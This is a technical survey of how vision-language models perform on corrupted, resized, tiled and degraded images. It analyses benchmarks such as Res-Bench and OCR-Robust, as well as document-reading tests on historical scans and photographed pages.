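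Software produces all the corruptions in these benchmarks except those in R-Bench's photographs. To compare one of them with real damage, Qiu and colleagues added synthetic motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs that each have a truly blurred counterpart. They then measured the distance between the collections with FID, which the LAION-C study also used. The distance to the truly blurred photographs was 22.9 for the sharp photographs and 15.9 after synthetic blur was added, a reduction of less than a third. FID also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions under synthetic and real blur. Testing that would require many more pairs like those R-Bench's robot collected, with enough questions for each type of damage.

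Real images also seldom have only one kind of damage. A photograph taken indoors at night and sent through a messaging app may be dark, noisy, blurred by a moving hand and heavily compressed. The benchmarks mostly apply one corruption per image, and the performance lost to several at once could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Their averages also are not weighted by how common each kind of damage is. For example, shifted colours count as much as motion blur in VLM-RobustBench's mean relative corruption error. A hospital or a delivery company would need to weight the results by how often each kind occurs in its own images.

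Models may have seen public benchmark questions in training. If a model has memorised an answer, adding noise to the image will not remove it, and the model will look more robust than it is. Testing without the image catches answers that the model can recall from the text alone, but misses those it recalls only when it recognises the picture, which can remain recognisable even when its details are lost. New photographs with new questions would avoid this problem, but would cost far more than using a script to corrupt existing images. Multiple-choice scoring also requires the model to choose an option, even when the most useful reply would be to ask for a better photograph.

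## Controlled changes of image resolution and tiling

A model's own resizing can make a corruption much milder before the image reaches the encoder, but enlarging images was among the most harmful changes in VLM-RobustBench. To isolate the effect of resizing, researchers keep an image's content fixed and vary only its size in pixels, how it is split into tiles, or how many tokens it becomes.

### Three ways of taking in an image

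- **Fixed square:** The original CLIP encoders mostly take a square of 224 or 336 pixels a side. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 336-pixel square always gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. LLaVA-1.5 works this way.
- **Tiling:** LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL cut a large picture into tiles and add a thumbnail to show the overall layout. InternVL picks a grid of up to 12 tiles that matches the picture's shape, resizes the picture to fill the grid, and cuts it into 448-pixel squares of 256 tokens each.
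- **Native resolution:** Recent Qwen-VL models process the picture in one piece at roughly its own size, and shrink it only if it exceeds a budget of pixels. The number of tokens grows with the picture's area.

In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL and Qwen-VL models the same pictures at sizes from 224 to 2,048 pixels. InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70.2% of questions, while Qwen-VL's token count grew 34 to 88 times. Raising the resolution therefore sharpens the picture for both model families, but greatly increases the number of tokens only for Qwen-VL.

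### Size limits of commercial services

The limits below come from Anthropic's *Vision* page, OpenAI's image guide and Google's *Media resolution* page, as they stood in autumn 2026. The last two columns show what happens to a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph.

| Models and setting | Limit | Size received (pixels) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 |
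| Older Claude models | 1,568 pixels a side and 1,568 tokens | 1,270 × 952 | 1,564 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | rejects images above 30,000 patches | 4,000 × 3,000 | 14,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1,824 × 1,368 | 2,942 |
| GPT-4o, default | 768 pixels on the short side | 1,024 × 768 | 765 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 wide | 1,064 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, "ultra high" | 2,240 tokens | about 3,400 wide | 2,160 |

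Google doesn't publish the pixel sizes, so *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) estimates the widths for Gemini from the smallest text that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read. Token counts are not comparable between companies, because a token covers a different area and has a different price in each system.

Higher resolution costs more. GPT-6 Astra's default setting uses almost five times as many tokens for this photograph as its "high" setting. Anthropic estimates that, at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a thousand images cost about $5 at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and $19 at 3,840 by 2,160.

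The limits can also shrink images unexpectedly. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* page, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch (1,075 by 1,520 pixels) is within the side limit of the older Claude models but exceeds their token limit, so it shrinks to 924 by 1,307. Defaults also change between versions. GPT-5.4's default allows 2,500 patches, while GPT-6 Astra's keeps nearly every accepted image at full size. If a benchmark of large photographs compares the two at their defaults, part of any improvement may come from the larger input rather than a better model.

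### Why one severity level means different amounts of damage

Suppose an experimenter adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and software then shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of k by k pixels. Each new pixel is the mean of k² independent errors, so

noise after shrinking = σ / k

Shrinking a picture from 2,000 to 500 pixels wide (k = 4) therefore reduces the standard deviation of its noise from 40 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 255, and its blur radius from 8 pixels to 2. If the experimenter resizes the picture before corrupting it, the model gets the full noise of 40 and the 8-pixel blur.

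Models also shrink the same file by different amounts, which changes how much noise remains. Current Claude models accept a picture of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels without shrinking it, so the noise stays at 40. An older Claude model receives it 1,269 pixels wide, which leaves noise of about 25, and an encoder that shrinks it to 336 pixels is left with about 7. Shrinking to 336 pixels still doesn't give the best picture, because it also removes the most detail.

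These figures are approximate for real software, which rarely averages equal blocks. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps only one pixel from each block, so the noise stays at 40. Averaging reduces independent noise much more than it reduces damage that spreads over many pixels, such as large blotches of colour.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured how much the order matters. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder where a model would expect a parrot, and recorded whether the model's answer followed the picture or the expectation. They then fitted

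log-odds(answer follows the picture) = a log τ − b π + c

where τ falls from 1 towards 0 as blur or noise increases, π is the strength of the model's expectation without the picture, and a, b and c are fitted constants. A larger a means that image clarity has more influence on the answer.

| Model | Input size (pixels) | a, full-size picture corrupted | a, picture corrupted at input size |
|---|---|---|---|
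| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| BakLLaVA | 336 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| InstructBLIP | 224 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Emu3 | 512 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

InstructBLIP seems unaffected by blur and noise when they are applied to the full-size images, but it is as sensitive as the other models when they are applied after resizing. Both methods are valid. Corrupting the full-size image shows what happens when someone uploads a grainy photograph, while corrupting it at the model's input size shows how well the model itself copes. Comparisons between models require the second method, because the first partly ranks them by how much their software shrinks the image.

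### Res-Bench

In *Res-Bench*, published at the AI conference AAAI, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shrinking images alone. They began with 69,840 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, kept those whose images exceeded 1,344 pixels in both width and height, and discarded any that two strong models could both answer without the image. After a manual review, 1,200 questions remained, 200 for each of six abilities. They resized every image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side in steps of 112.

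Their main measure of instability is the absolute continuous error (ACE), which adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

ACE = Σ_i | acc_{i+1} − acc_i |

The relative version, RCE, divides ACE by the model's average accuracy. ACE counts both rises and falls in accuracy as instability, so the last column below adds up only the falls, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Input method | 112 px (%) | 448 px (%) | 1,344 px (%) | ACE (points) | Falls only (points) |
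|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 36.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | tiled | 36.3 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | tiled | 40.3 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 42.0 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 33.3 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | commercial | 42.0 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
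| GPT-4o | commercial | 42.3 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 15.7 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models pervasively lack robustness to resolution, and that native-resolution models are more accurate but less stable than tiled ones. The drops in accuracy support neither claim well. MiniCPM-o's accuracy rose or stayed level at every step, so its ACE of 22.2 points consists entirely of improvement. No model's drops totalled more than 3.1 points over 11 steps, and one point is only 12 of the 1,200 questions. Kimi-VL, a native-resolution model, had smaller total drops than the tiled LLaVA-OneVision.

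The table shows that Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL need larger images. They score 3 to 6 points below InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision at 112 pixels, but 2 to 6 points above them at 1,344 pixels. One likely reason is that InternVL enlarges small images to fill a 448-pixel tile, which it encodes as 256 tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL encodes a 112-pixel square as about 16 tokens unless the test software enlarges it first.

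The effect of size also depends on the task. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the fitted trend rises by about 2 points for coarse perception, such as recognising the type of scene, and by about 46 points for reading text.

Li and colleagues tested whether models do worse on small pictures because detail is lost or because the pictures have few tokens. They padded the pictures with blank pixels, which adds tokens but no information. They also tried super-resolution, in which a trained model (here DiffIR) enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL.

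| Starting size | Final size | Unaltered (%) | Padded (%) | Super-resolution (%) | Real picture at the final size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 448 px | 44.5 | 44.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| 448 px | 896 px | 53.2 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 59.8 |

Super-resolution recovered about a third of the lost accuracy in both cases. But at 448 pixels, blank padding did almost as well, so most of that gain may come from the extra tokens and not from restored detail. Too much padding did slight harm, as accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the 224-pixel pictures were extended to 1,232 pixels. The experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary enlargement, which would add tokens but no new detail.

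Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions at mixed resolutions raised its average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.8%, but ACE hardly changed, falling from 22.4 to 22.0 points. RCE improved mostly because its denominator, accuracy, increased.

### Enlarging and padding without new content

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, instead made images 1.5 to 6 times larger and tested ten open models on 1,000 questions. They measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the sizes.

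| Model | Enlarged (%) | Padded in both directions (%) | Padded in one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 89.0 | 70.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77.7 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 86.6 | 84.2 |

Plain enlargement seriously harms Qwen3-VL-8B's performance, even though it removes no detail. VLM-RobustBench also tested Qwen3-VL, so this result makes the large losses it reports from upsampling more believable. Native resolution alone doesn't explain the harm, because Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, which also use it, handle enlargement far better.

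Padding in one direction makes a picture very wide or tall. It adds fewer tokens than padding in both directions but did more harm, especially to Pixtral and Llama. Schild and de Melo infer that unusual shapes disturb how these models encode position, and that this matters more than attention spread over blank tokens. But for models with a size limit, padding can cause the software to shrink the picture, which can reduce the visible detail.

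Their stronger conclusion is that only a small fraction of errors reflect real limits in reasoning, because many wrong answers became right under at least one altered version. This happened to 77% of Llama's errors. But a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five versions right 76% of the time, so much of this apparent recovery could be luck.

### Crossing a tile boundary

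Tile grids change in discrete steps, so a tiny resize can rearrange the encoder's entire input. In one example from *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo et al., 2026), a one-pixel difference in height switches MiniCPM-V 4.5 from four tiles to two and changes a correct answer into a wrong one.

A systematic test of changes in tiling and token grid covered seven models and four question sets. Each picture appeared in two pairs, and the images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width. In one pair that pixel changed the tiling or the token grid, and in the control pair it did not. Answers switched between right and wrong an average of 5.6 percentage points more often when the tiling or grid changed. The excess was 3.8 points for general photographs (VQAv2), 4.6 for charts, 6.6 for text in photographs and 7.3 for documents. Some InternVL figures are imprecise because they rest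 on as few as 22 pictures. The excess counts switches in both directions, so it does not measure loss of accuracy.

Because a one-pixel resize slightly alters the pixels, Lin and colleagues also kept the picture identical and forced the model to use the other grid. In all four model families tested this way, switching the grid changed more answers than changing the picture did, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

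In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by the grid, the model could still read out the correct information when told what to read, so the detail was often still available. Always using the finer of the two grids made answers more consistent and raised accuracy by 3.0 points for MiniCPM (with 38% more tokens), 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT (24% more) and 0.7 for InternVL3 (44% more). Qwen3-VL's accuracy did not improve.

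In corruption benchmarks, a rotation, crop or enlargement that changes an image's dimensions may therefore also change the tiling grid. Some of the resulting errors would then come from the new grid and not from the corruption. An experimenter can check for this by testing an uncorrupted image with the same dimensions.

### More tiles, more tokens

Vohra and Xu tested whether cutting up large photographs before sending them helps commercial models. They asked 601 questions about small objects in everyday, satellite and surveillance images. They sent each photograph whole, or as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles. They also tested two-step zoom. Here the model begins by choosing the part of the photograph that matters for the question, and software then sends it a full-resolution crop of that part.

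| Model | Whole photograph (%) | Up to nine tiles (%) | Two-step zoom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The OpenAI models scored low on whole photographs mostly because the service rejected 215 of them, and rejections count as wrong answers. Sol scored 79.0% on the rest. For Claude and Gemini, tiles added 11 to 15 points. Undoing the services' shrinking explains only part of this gain, because tiles also added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on the 304 photographs that Claude had received at full size. A small object fills more of a tile than of the whole scene, which may make it easier to find. Zooming used only about 40% as many image tokens as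 tiling.

Splitting an image into more tiles doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), which compared tile counts, a 2 × 2 grid raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 71.3% to 73.5%, but every tiled version did worse than the untiled one on TextVQA, perhaps because tiles separate pieces of text that belong together. Tiling can also greatly enlarge small images. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a useful control for this, which resizes the image exactly as the tiling software would but leaves it uncut.

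Zhao and colleagues estimated the return on extra tokens from 26 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They modelled the error rate as

L = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of image tokens, e is an error floor, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The median β for Qwen-VL was 0.17. Doubling the tokens therefore removes about 11% of the error that depends on them, while by their cost estimate it raises the language model's computation on the prompt by about 70%. They could not estimate β reliably for InternVL, whose token count barely varied.

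Researchers have done less testing of the interpolation method, which sets how software calculates new pixels. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) converted time series into greyscale images and resized them in several ways for a pretrained encoder. Accuracy was 81.6% with nearest-neighbour resizing, 80.6% with the Lanczos filter and 79.1% with bicubic interpolation. Changing only the interpolation method therefore changed accuracy by up to 2.5 points, more than many of the corruptions in VLM-RobustBench did. The ranking may not hold for photographs, which look very different from these images.

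### What benchmark reports need to disclose

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) documents its resizing well. It scales every road scene to fit within 800 by 600 pixels, keeps the proportions and names the Lanczos filter, so anyone can reproduce the files. For a corruption benchmark, a reader would also need to know:

- the original size of the pictures, and whether the corruption came before or after any resizing;
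- the size and number of tokens that each model received, with its tile limit, pixel budget or detail setting;
- the interpolation filter, any cropping or padding, and the file format and compression quality;
- the model version and test date, since providers change their defaults;
- how many images the service rejected, and whether those count as errors.

Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating corruption strength in the pixels the model receives. The noise in the earlier example would then be "standard deviation 10 at 500 pixels" for one model and "40 at 2,000 pixels" for another, although both started from the same file. Experimenters testing commercial models can prevent unnoticed resizing by shrinking the images themselves before adding the corruption. Anthropic also offers a setting that returns an error for an oversized image instead of shrinking it.

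## Reading tests on degraded documents, scans and screenshots

Shrinking an image reduces accuracy only slightly when a question is about the type of scene, but greatly when the answer is in small print. A dog is still recognisable from its outline and surroundings when blur hides the texture of its fur, whereas a 6 and a 0 may differ by only a few pixels, and often nothing else on the page shows which one is right. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 systems that convert page images into text. One of them copied a shipping total of $426,370 as $420,370, although the page also gave the amount in words. Any tax or balance calculated from that total will also be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

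Small error rates also add up over a string of characters. If a model reads each character correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it reads a 10-character serial number correctly with probability q¹⁰. That is about 90% when q is 0.99 and about 60% when q is 0.95.

### How many pixels a letter gets

Printers measure type in points of 1/72 inch, so for type of p points

height of type in pixels = (p / 72) × (page height in pixels / page height in inches)

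An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,508 pixels high, and 10-point type on it is about 42 pixels high. If software shrinks the whole page to fit a 336-pixel square, the type is only about 4 pixels high. Since the point size includes room for tall letters and descending strokes, a lower-case "e" gets about 2 pixels, too few to tell it from a "c". A 14-pixel patch covers about three lines of print.

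Current services keep much more detail. At the 1,307-pixel page height that Anthropic gives for older Claude models, 10-point type is about 15.5 pixels high and a 6-point footnote about 9. The limits for newer Claude models allow a page height of about 2,300 pixels, which makes the same type about 27 and 16 pixels high.

Screenshots from large displays shrink too, so text 16 pixels high on a 3,840 by 2,160 screen reaches the older Claude models at about 6 pixels and the newer ones at about 11. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate apps, includes a condition that shrinks text and controls throughout an app, as a display or browser zoom setting would. Halving the text size this way leaves each letter with as few pixels as halving the whole screenshot would.

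### OCR-Robust

Cheng and colleagues used OCR-Robust to test reasoning about text in corrupted images. OCR stands for optical character recognition, the conversion of pictures of text into characters. OCR-Robust has 812 questions in two sets. The text set has 482 questions on documents, street signs, receipts, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics problems, and the structured set has 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

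The benchmark applies five corruptions at three severities each, for 15 conditions. If A is a model's accuracy on clean images and A_c is its accuracy under condition c,

average retention = mean over c of min( A_c / A, 1 )

worst-case retention = ( minimum over c of A_c ) / A

The cap at 1 prevents a gain under one corruption from offsetting a loss under another. Cheng and colleagues report an average worst-case retention across the 18 systems of 0.826 on the text set and 0.676 on the structured set, although the 18 published values average 0.83 and 0.69. In the table below, "worst" is the accuracy under the most harmful condition, calculated from the published figures.

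| System | Text: clean (%) | Text: retention | Text: worst (%) | Structured: clean (%) | Structured: retention | Structured: worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 | 0.920 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 0.860 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 0.799 | 59.7 | 71.8 | 0.717 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 | 0.882 | 53.4 | 49.7 | 0.762 | 37.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 0.753 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 0.805 | 21.2 |
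| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 0.875 | 69.7 | 78.2 | 0.624 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2 | 0.770 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 0.632 | 31.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 0.794 | 49.9 | 61.5 | 0.650 | 40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8 | 0.838 | 46.8 | 55.5 | 0.738 | 40.9 |

Averages hide much of the damage to charts and tables. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's retention on the structured set averaged 0.892 but fell to 0.624 under the worst condition. Reading a chart can depend on a thin line or on matching a colour to its legend, whereas a damaged sentence still has other words that help make sense of it. Image size may also contribute, because the corruptions have fixed strengths in pixels, and a 5-pixel shift does more harm to a small chart than to a large document scan.

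Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering raises clean accuracy without reliably improving robustness. This is true of worst-case retention on the structured set, which is almost equal for the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. But the thinking version's accuracy under its worst condition was still about 18 points higher. Asking the ordinary version to reason step by step had a similar effect. Its clean accuracy rose from 49.4% to 76.1% and its worst accuracy from 31.2% to about 45%, while retention fell slightly. Reasoning is therefore useful for getting correct answers from poor charts, although the thinking mode made little difference for Gemini-3-Flash.

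Two of the 18 systems were pipelines, in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 first extracted the text and a language model then answered from the text alone. GPT-5.1 did worse this way than when it saw the image, especially on the structured set. The pipeline's high retention there is weak evidence of robustness, because it answered only 26.4% correctly on clean images. Extracted text leaves out details such as the height of an unlabelled bar or the shape of a triangle, so this result reflects missing information more than corruption. A stronger language model, Gemini-3-Flash in thinking mode, raised the pipeline's clean accuracy on the structured set to 48.8%, still far below the 69.7% that model reached when it saw the image.

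### How the choice of corruptions affects the ranking

Cheng and colleagues chose the five corruptions by testing 18 on six models with 100 questions. They looked for corruptions that did substantial harm, affected some models more than others and did steadily more harm as severity increased. They chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic stretching, snow and "colour shift", which moves the red, green and blue parts of the picture apart by a few pixels. They left out pixelation, the most harmful candidate, because it made characters unrecognisable. They also left out fog, frost, reduced contrast and the wavy moiré patterns typical of photographed screens, because each lowered accuracy by less than 5% in relative terms. JPEG compression was not among the candidates.

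OCR-Robust therefore exaggerates both the typical harm and the differences between models, and Cheng and colleagues say that they do not aim to simulate real degradation. When they repeated the selection on resampled pilot questions, elastic stretching was among the final five corruptions 98.4% of the time, but colour shift only 44.2%. Colour shift is one of the main causes of the low scores on charts and tables, where several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy under it. With another plausible choice of corruptions, the gap between the two sets could be noticeably smaller. The selection may also favour Gemini, which leads the ranking, because the corruptions were chosen for the harm they did to GPT-5.2, Qwen and InternVL models in a pilot that did not include Gemini.

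Close rankings are uncertain. InternVL3.5-38B's worst-case retention on the structured set has a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.73, so its lower score than the smaller 14B model's may be due to chance. Worst-case retention is also the minimum of 15 noisy scores, which makes every model look somewhat worse than it is, and more so on the smaller set.

A pilot tested GPT-5.1 on the text set with pairs of corruptions. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, 1.9 times the sum of their separate losses. For the eight other pairs with a defined ratio, the combined loss ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 times the sum. Many of these losses were only a few points, so the ratios are rough, but adding up separate losses can underestimate the combined loss.

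### Copying or correcting

A model can also misread text that is sharp. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean web text, then rendered the pages as images. They scrambled the letters inside words or replaced letters with similar-looking or random ones. The correct transcription is the altered text, so a model that turns "prbolem" into "problem" makes an error.

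The table shows the word error rate on clean English pages and the increase, in percentage points, for each kind of alteration. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words on the page. Specialised models are multimodal models trained mainly to transcribe documents.

| System | Type | Clean (%) | Scrambled | Similar letters | Random letters |
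|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 0.16 | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | specialised | 0.25 | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 0.34 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general | 0.40 | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.30 | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general | 1.38 | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

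Lee and colleagues attribute the larger increases to stronger language priors. Gemini-3-Flash is a clear exception, and most of the other general models tested were small, so faithful copying does not seem to require a traditional system. Tesseract's stability is also of limited use in Korean because it got 40% of words wrong even on clean pages.

Restoring the original spelling accounted for 59% of olmOCR's errors on scrambled words, 46% of InternVL3.5's and none of Tesseract's or Gemini-3-Flash's. The paper describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but they must be shares of the errors, because olmOCR got only 4.8% of scrambled words wrong. olmOCR therefore silently corrected about 3% of the scrambled words.

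When some words on a page were scrambled, most of the extra errors were in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. About 93% of the words were unaltered, so they account for roughly nine tenths of the increase. The error rate on altered words was not much higher, at 4.0%. This pattern fits the model skipping or garbling passages better than it fits the model correcting individual words.

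To study correction, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model corrected 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words whose letters had been replaced with similar-looking ones, but no words with random letters. It never corrected scrambled words of eight or more letters. In several layers, the model gave the altered word more attention than the original, so it had not simply failed to detect the change. Of the 20 scrambled words it corrected, 19 were in the quarter of scrambled words whose internal representations had changed least.

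Telling two Qwen models to copy everything exactly, including typing errors, reduced the added errors by about 30% to 50%. It also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

### What this implies for a blurred word

Lee and colleagues' pages were sharp, so the models had enough visual evidence to copy every word. Blur weakens that evidence and should give the language prior more influence. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of the effect:

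P(word | image) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word)

Suppose a document contains the misspelling "recieve". In sharp print, the image fits "recieve" 1,000 times better than "receive", while the context favours "receive" by 100 to 1. Combined, the evidence favours the misspelling by 10 to 1. If blur reduces the visual advantage from 1,000 to 10, the evidence favours the correct spelling by 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't explicitly calculate them, but they show why silent correction should become more common as print gets worse.

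The same tendency to favor likely words helps with ordinary text, since the likely word is usually the printed one, but it can't help with a total that could equally be 426,370 or 420,370. A model may therefore transcribe nearly all of a blurred letter correctly and still get its names, dates and amounts wrong, and these errors will look like normal text.

Lee and colleagues also tested strings that models can't guess from context, using 10-character product codes in 150 real product documents. They scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of codes found with the share of reported codes that were correct. Multimodal models that read the pages directly had a median score of 68.6%, while pipelines that transcribed the pages first had a median of 93.5%. This is the opposite of the result in OCR-Robust, perhaps because copying a code requires only its characters, while reading a chart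 requires its layout. The pipelines also had the advantage of using the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the codes, while the direct models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### Historical scans

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tests reading on 175 typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, taken from black-and-white microfilm scans with heavy noise and overlapping marks. The character error rate (CER) counts wrong, missing and added characters, as the word error rate (WER) does for words.

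| System | Type | Mean CER (%) | Median CER (%) | Mean WER (%) | Median WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | general | 11.17 | 1.72 | 15.12 | 5.01 |
| Gemma 4 | general | 10.06 | 3.27 | 24.29 | 9.40 |
| Surya-OCR | specialised | 8.87 | 4.00 | 19.13 | 11.38 |
| docTR | traditional | 10.23 | 5.74 | 31.43 | 25.15 |
| Tesseract | traditional | 20.92 | 11.86 | 41.21 | 29.63 |

Qwen 3.6 had by far the lowest median character error rate, at 1.72%, but its mean of 11.17% was slightly worse than docTR's. The worse half of its pages must therefore average more than 20%. Gardella and colleagues found that multimodal models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated text endlessly, often where the page had long rows of dots. For a large archive, checking for such failures may matter more than a small improvement on typical pages. The test used only models that run locally,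 so it excluded the strongest commercial ones.

The multimodal models also sometimes corrected the typists' spelling. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" uncorrected. Some models added people to lists of names or replaced one country with another, often where the print was clearly legible. The models were told to mark illegible text, but in a region with no readable text, most of the models compared wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. An invented name barely changes the character error rate but could mislead a human-rights investigation. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their frequency is uncertain.

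Greif and Griesshaber (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, also found that the best multimodal model beat conventional OCR on German city directories from 1754 to 1870. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, fine-tuned two models on eighteenth-century print and tested them on about 10,000 lines from other books. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a character error rate of 0.60%, against 1.05% for TrOCR, a dedicated text-recognition model. The rates were 0.50% and 0.82% on colour scans, and 0.77% and 1.46% on poorer black-and-white scans. TrOCR's error rate thus rose more on the poorer scans, although the two sets of scans may also contain different books. Qwen again modernised some old spellings without marking the changes.

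### Photographs of pages and screens

For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed or displayed 1,355 document pages and captured each one in five ways: with a scanner, after bending or crumpling it, from a screen, in difficult light, and at an angle. The score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of text, tables and formulas. Gemini-3 Pro scored between 88.9 and 89.5 in all five conditions. PP-StructureV3, a pipeline of separate layout and recognition programs, fell from 84.7 on scans to 59.3 on bent pages and 38.0 on pages photographed at an angle. Traditional pipelines often look for straight, horizontal lines of text, and a tilted camera makes those lines slant.

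PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a specialised model with 0.9 billion parameters, came first with scores of 92.5 to 94.7. Cui and colleagues infer that specialised training matters more than size, but their team at Baidu develops this model. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tests the same model on newly generated pages, where it comes well below the leaders.

That benchmark has three versions of each of its 1,475 pages: a clean image, one that software has degraded to imitate effects such as ageing, photocopying and bad light, and one with real damage. The versions with real damage include phone photographs of prints and photocopies, photographs of screens, and screenshots compressed by social media. Scores again combine text, tables and formulas.

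| System | Type | Clean | Simulated damage | Real damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | specialised | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | specialised | 79.6 | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | specialised | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |

The best general models lead on pages with real damage, although the best specialised model leads on clean ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol, also a general model, lost 12.6 points on damaged pages. The errors can be serious and still look plausible. In one compressed screenshot, a model misread a subscription price of $99–499 a month as $39–99, though it had read the clean version correctly.

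### Where simulated and real damage agree

This benchmark allows a direct comparison because the page content is identical in all three versions. General multimodal models lost the least under both kinds of damage, at 1.8 points on simulated damage and 9.3 on real damage. Specialised models that transcribe a page in one step lost 4.1 and 13.0 points, and multi-stage systems lost the most, at 5.2 and 14.2.

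The agreement is weaker for individual models. Across the 58 models, the losses on simulated and real damage have a correlation of roughly 0.6, so one predicts only about a third of the variation in the other. Even this somewhat overstates the agreement, because both losses are measured from the same clean score. Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, lost 0.8 points on simulated damage but gained 1.9 on real damage.

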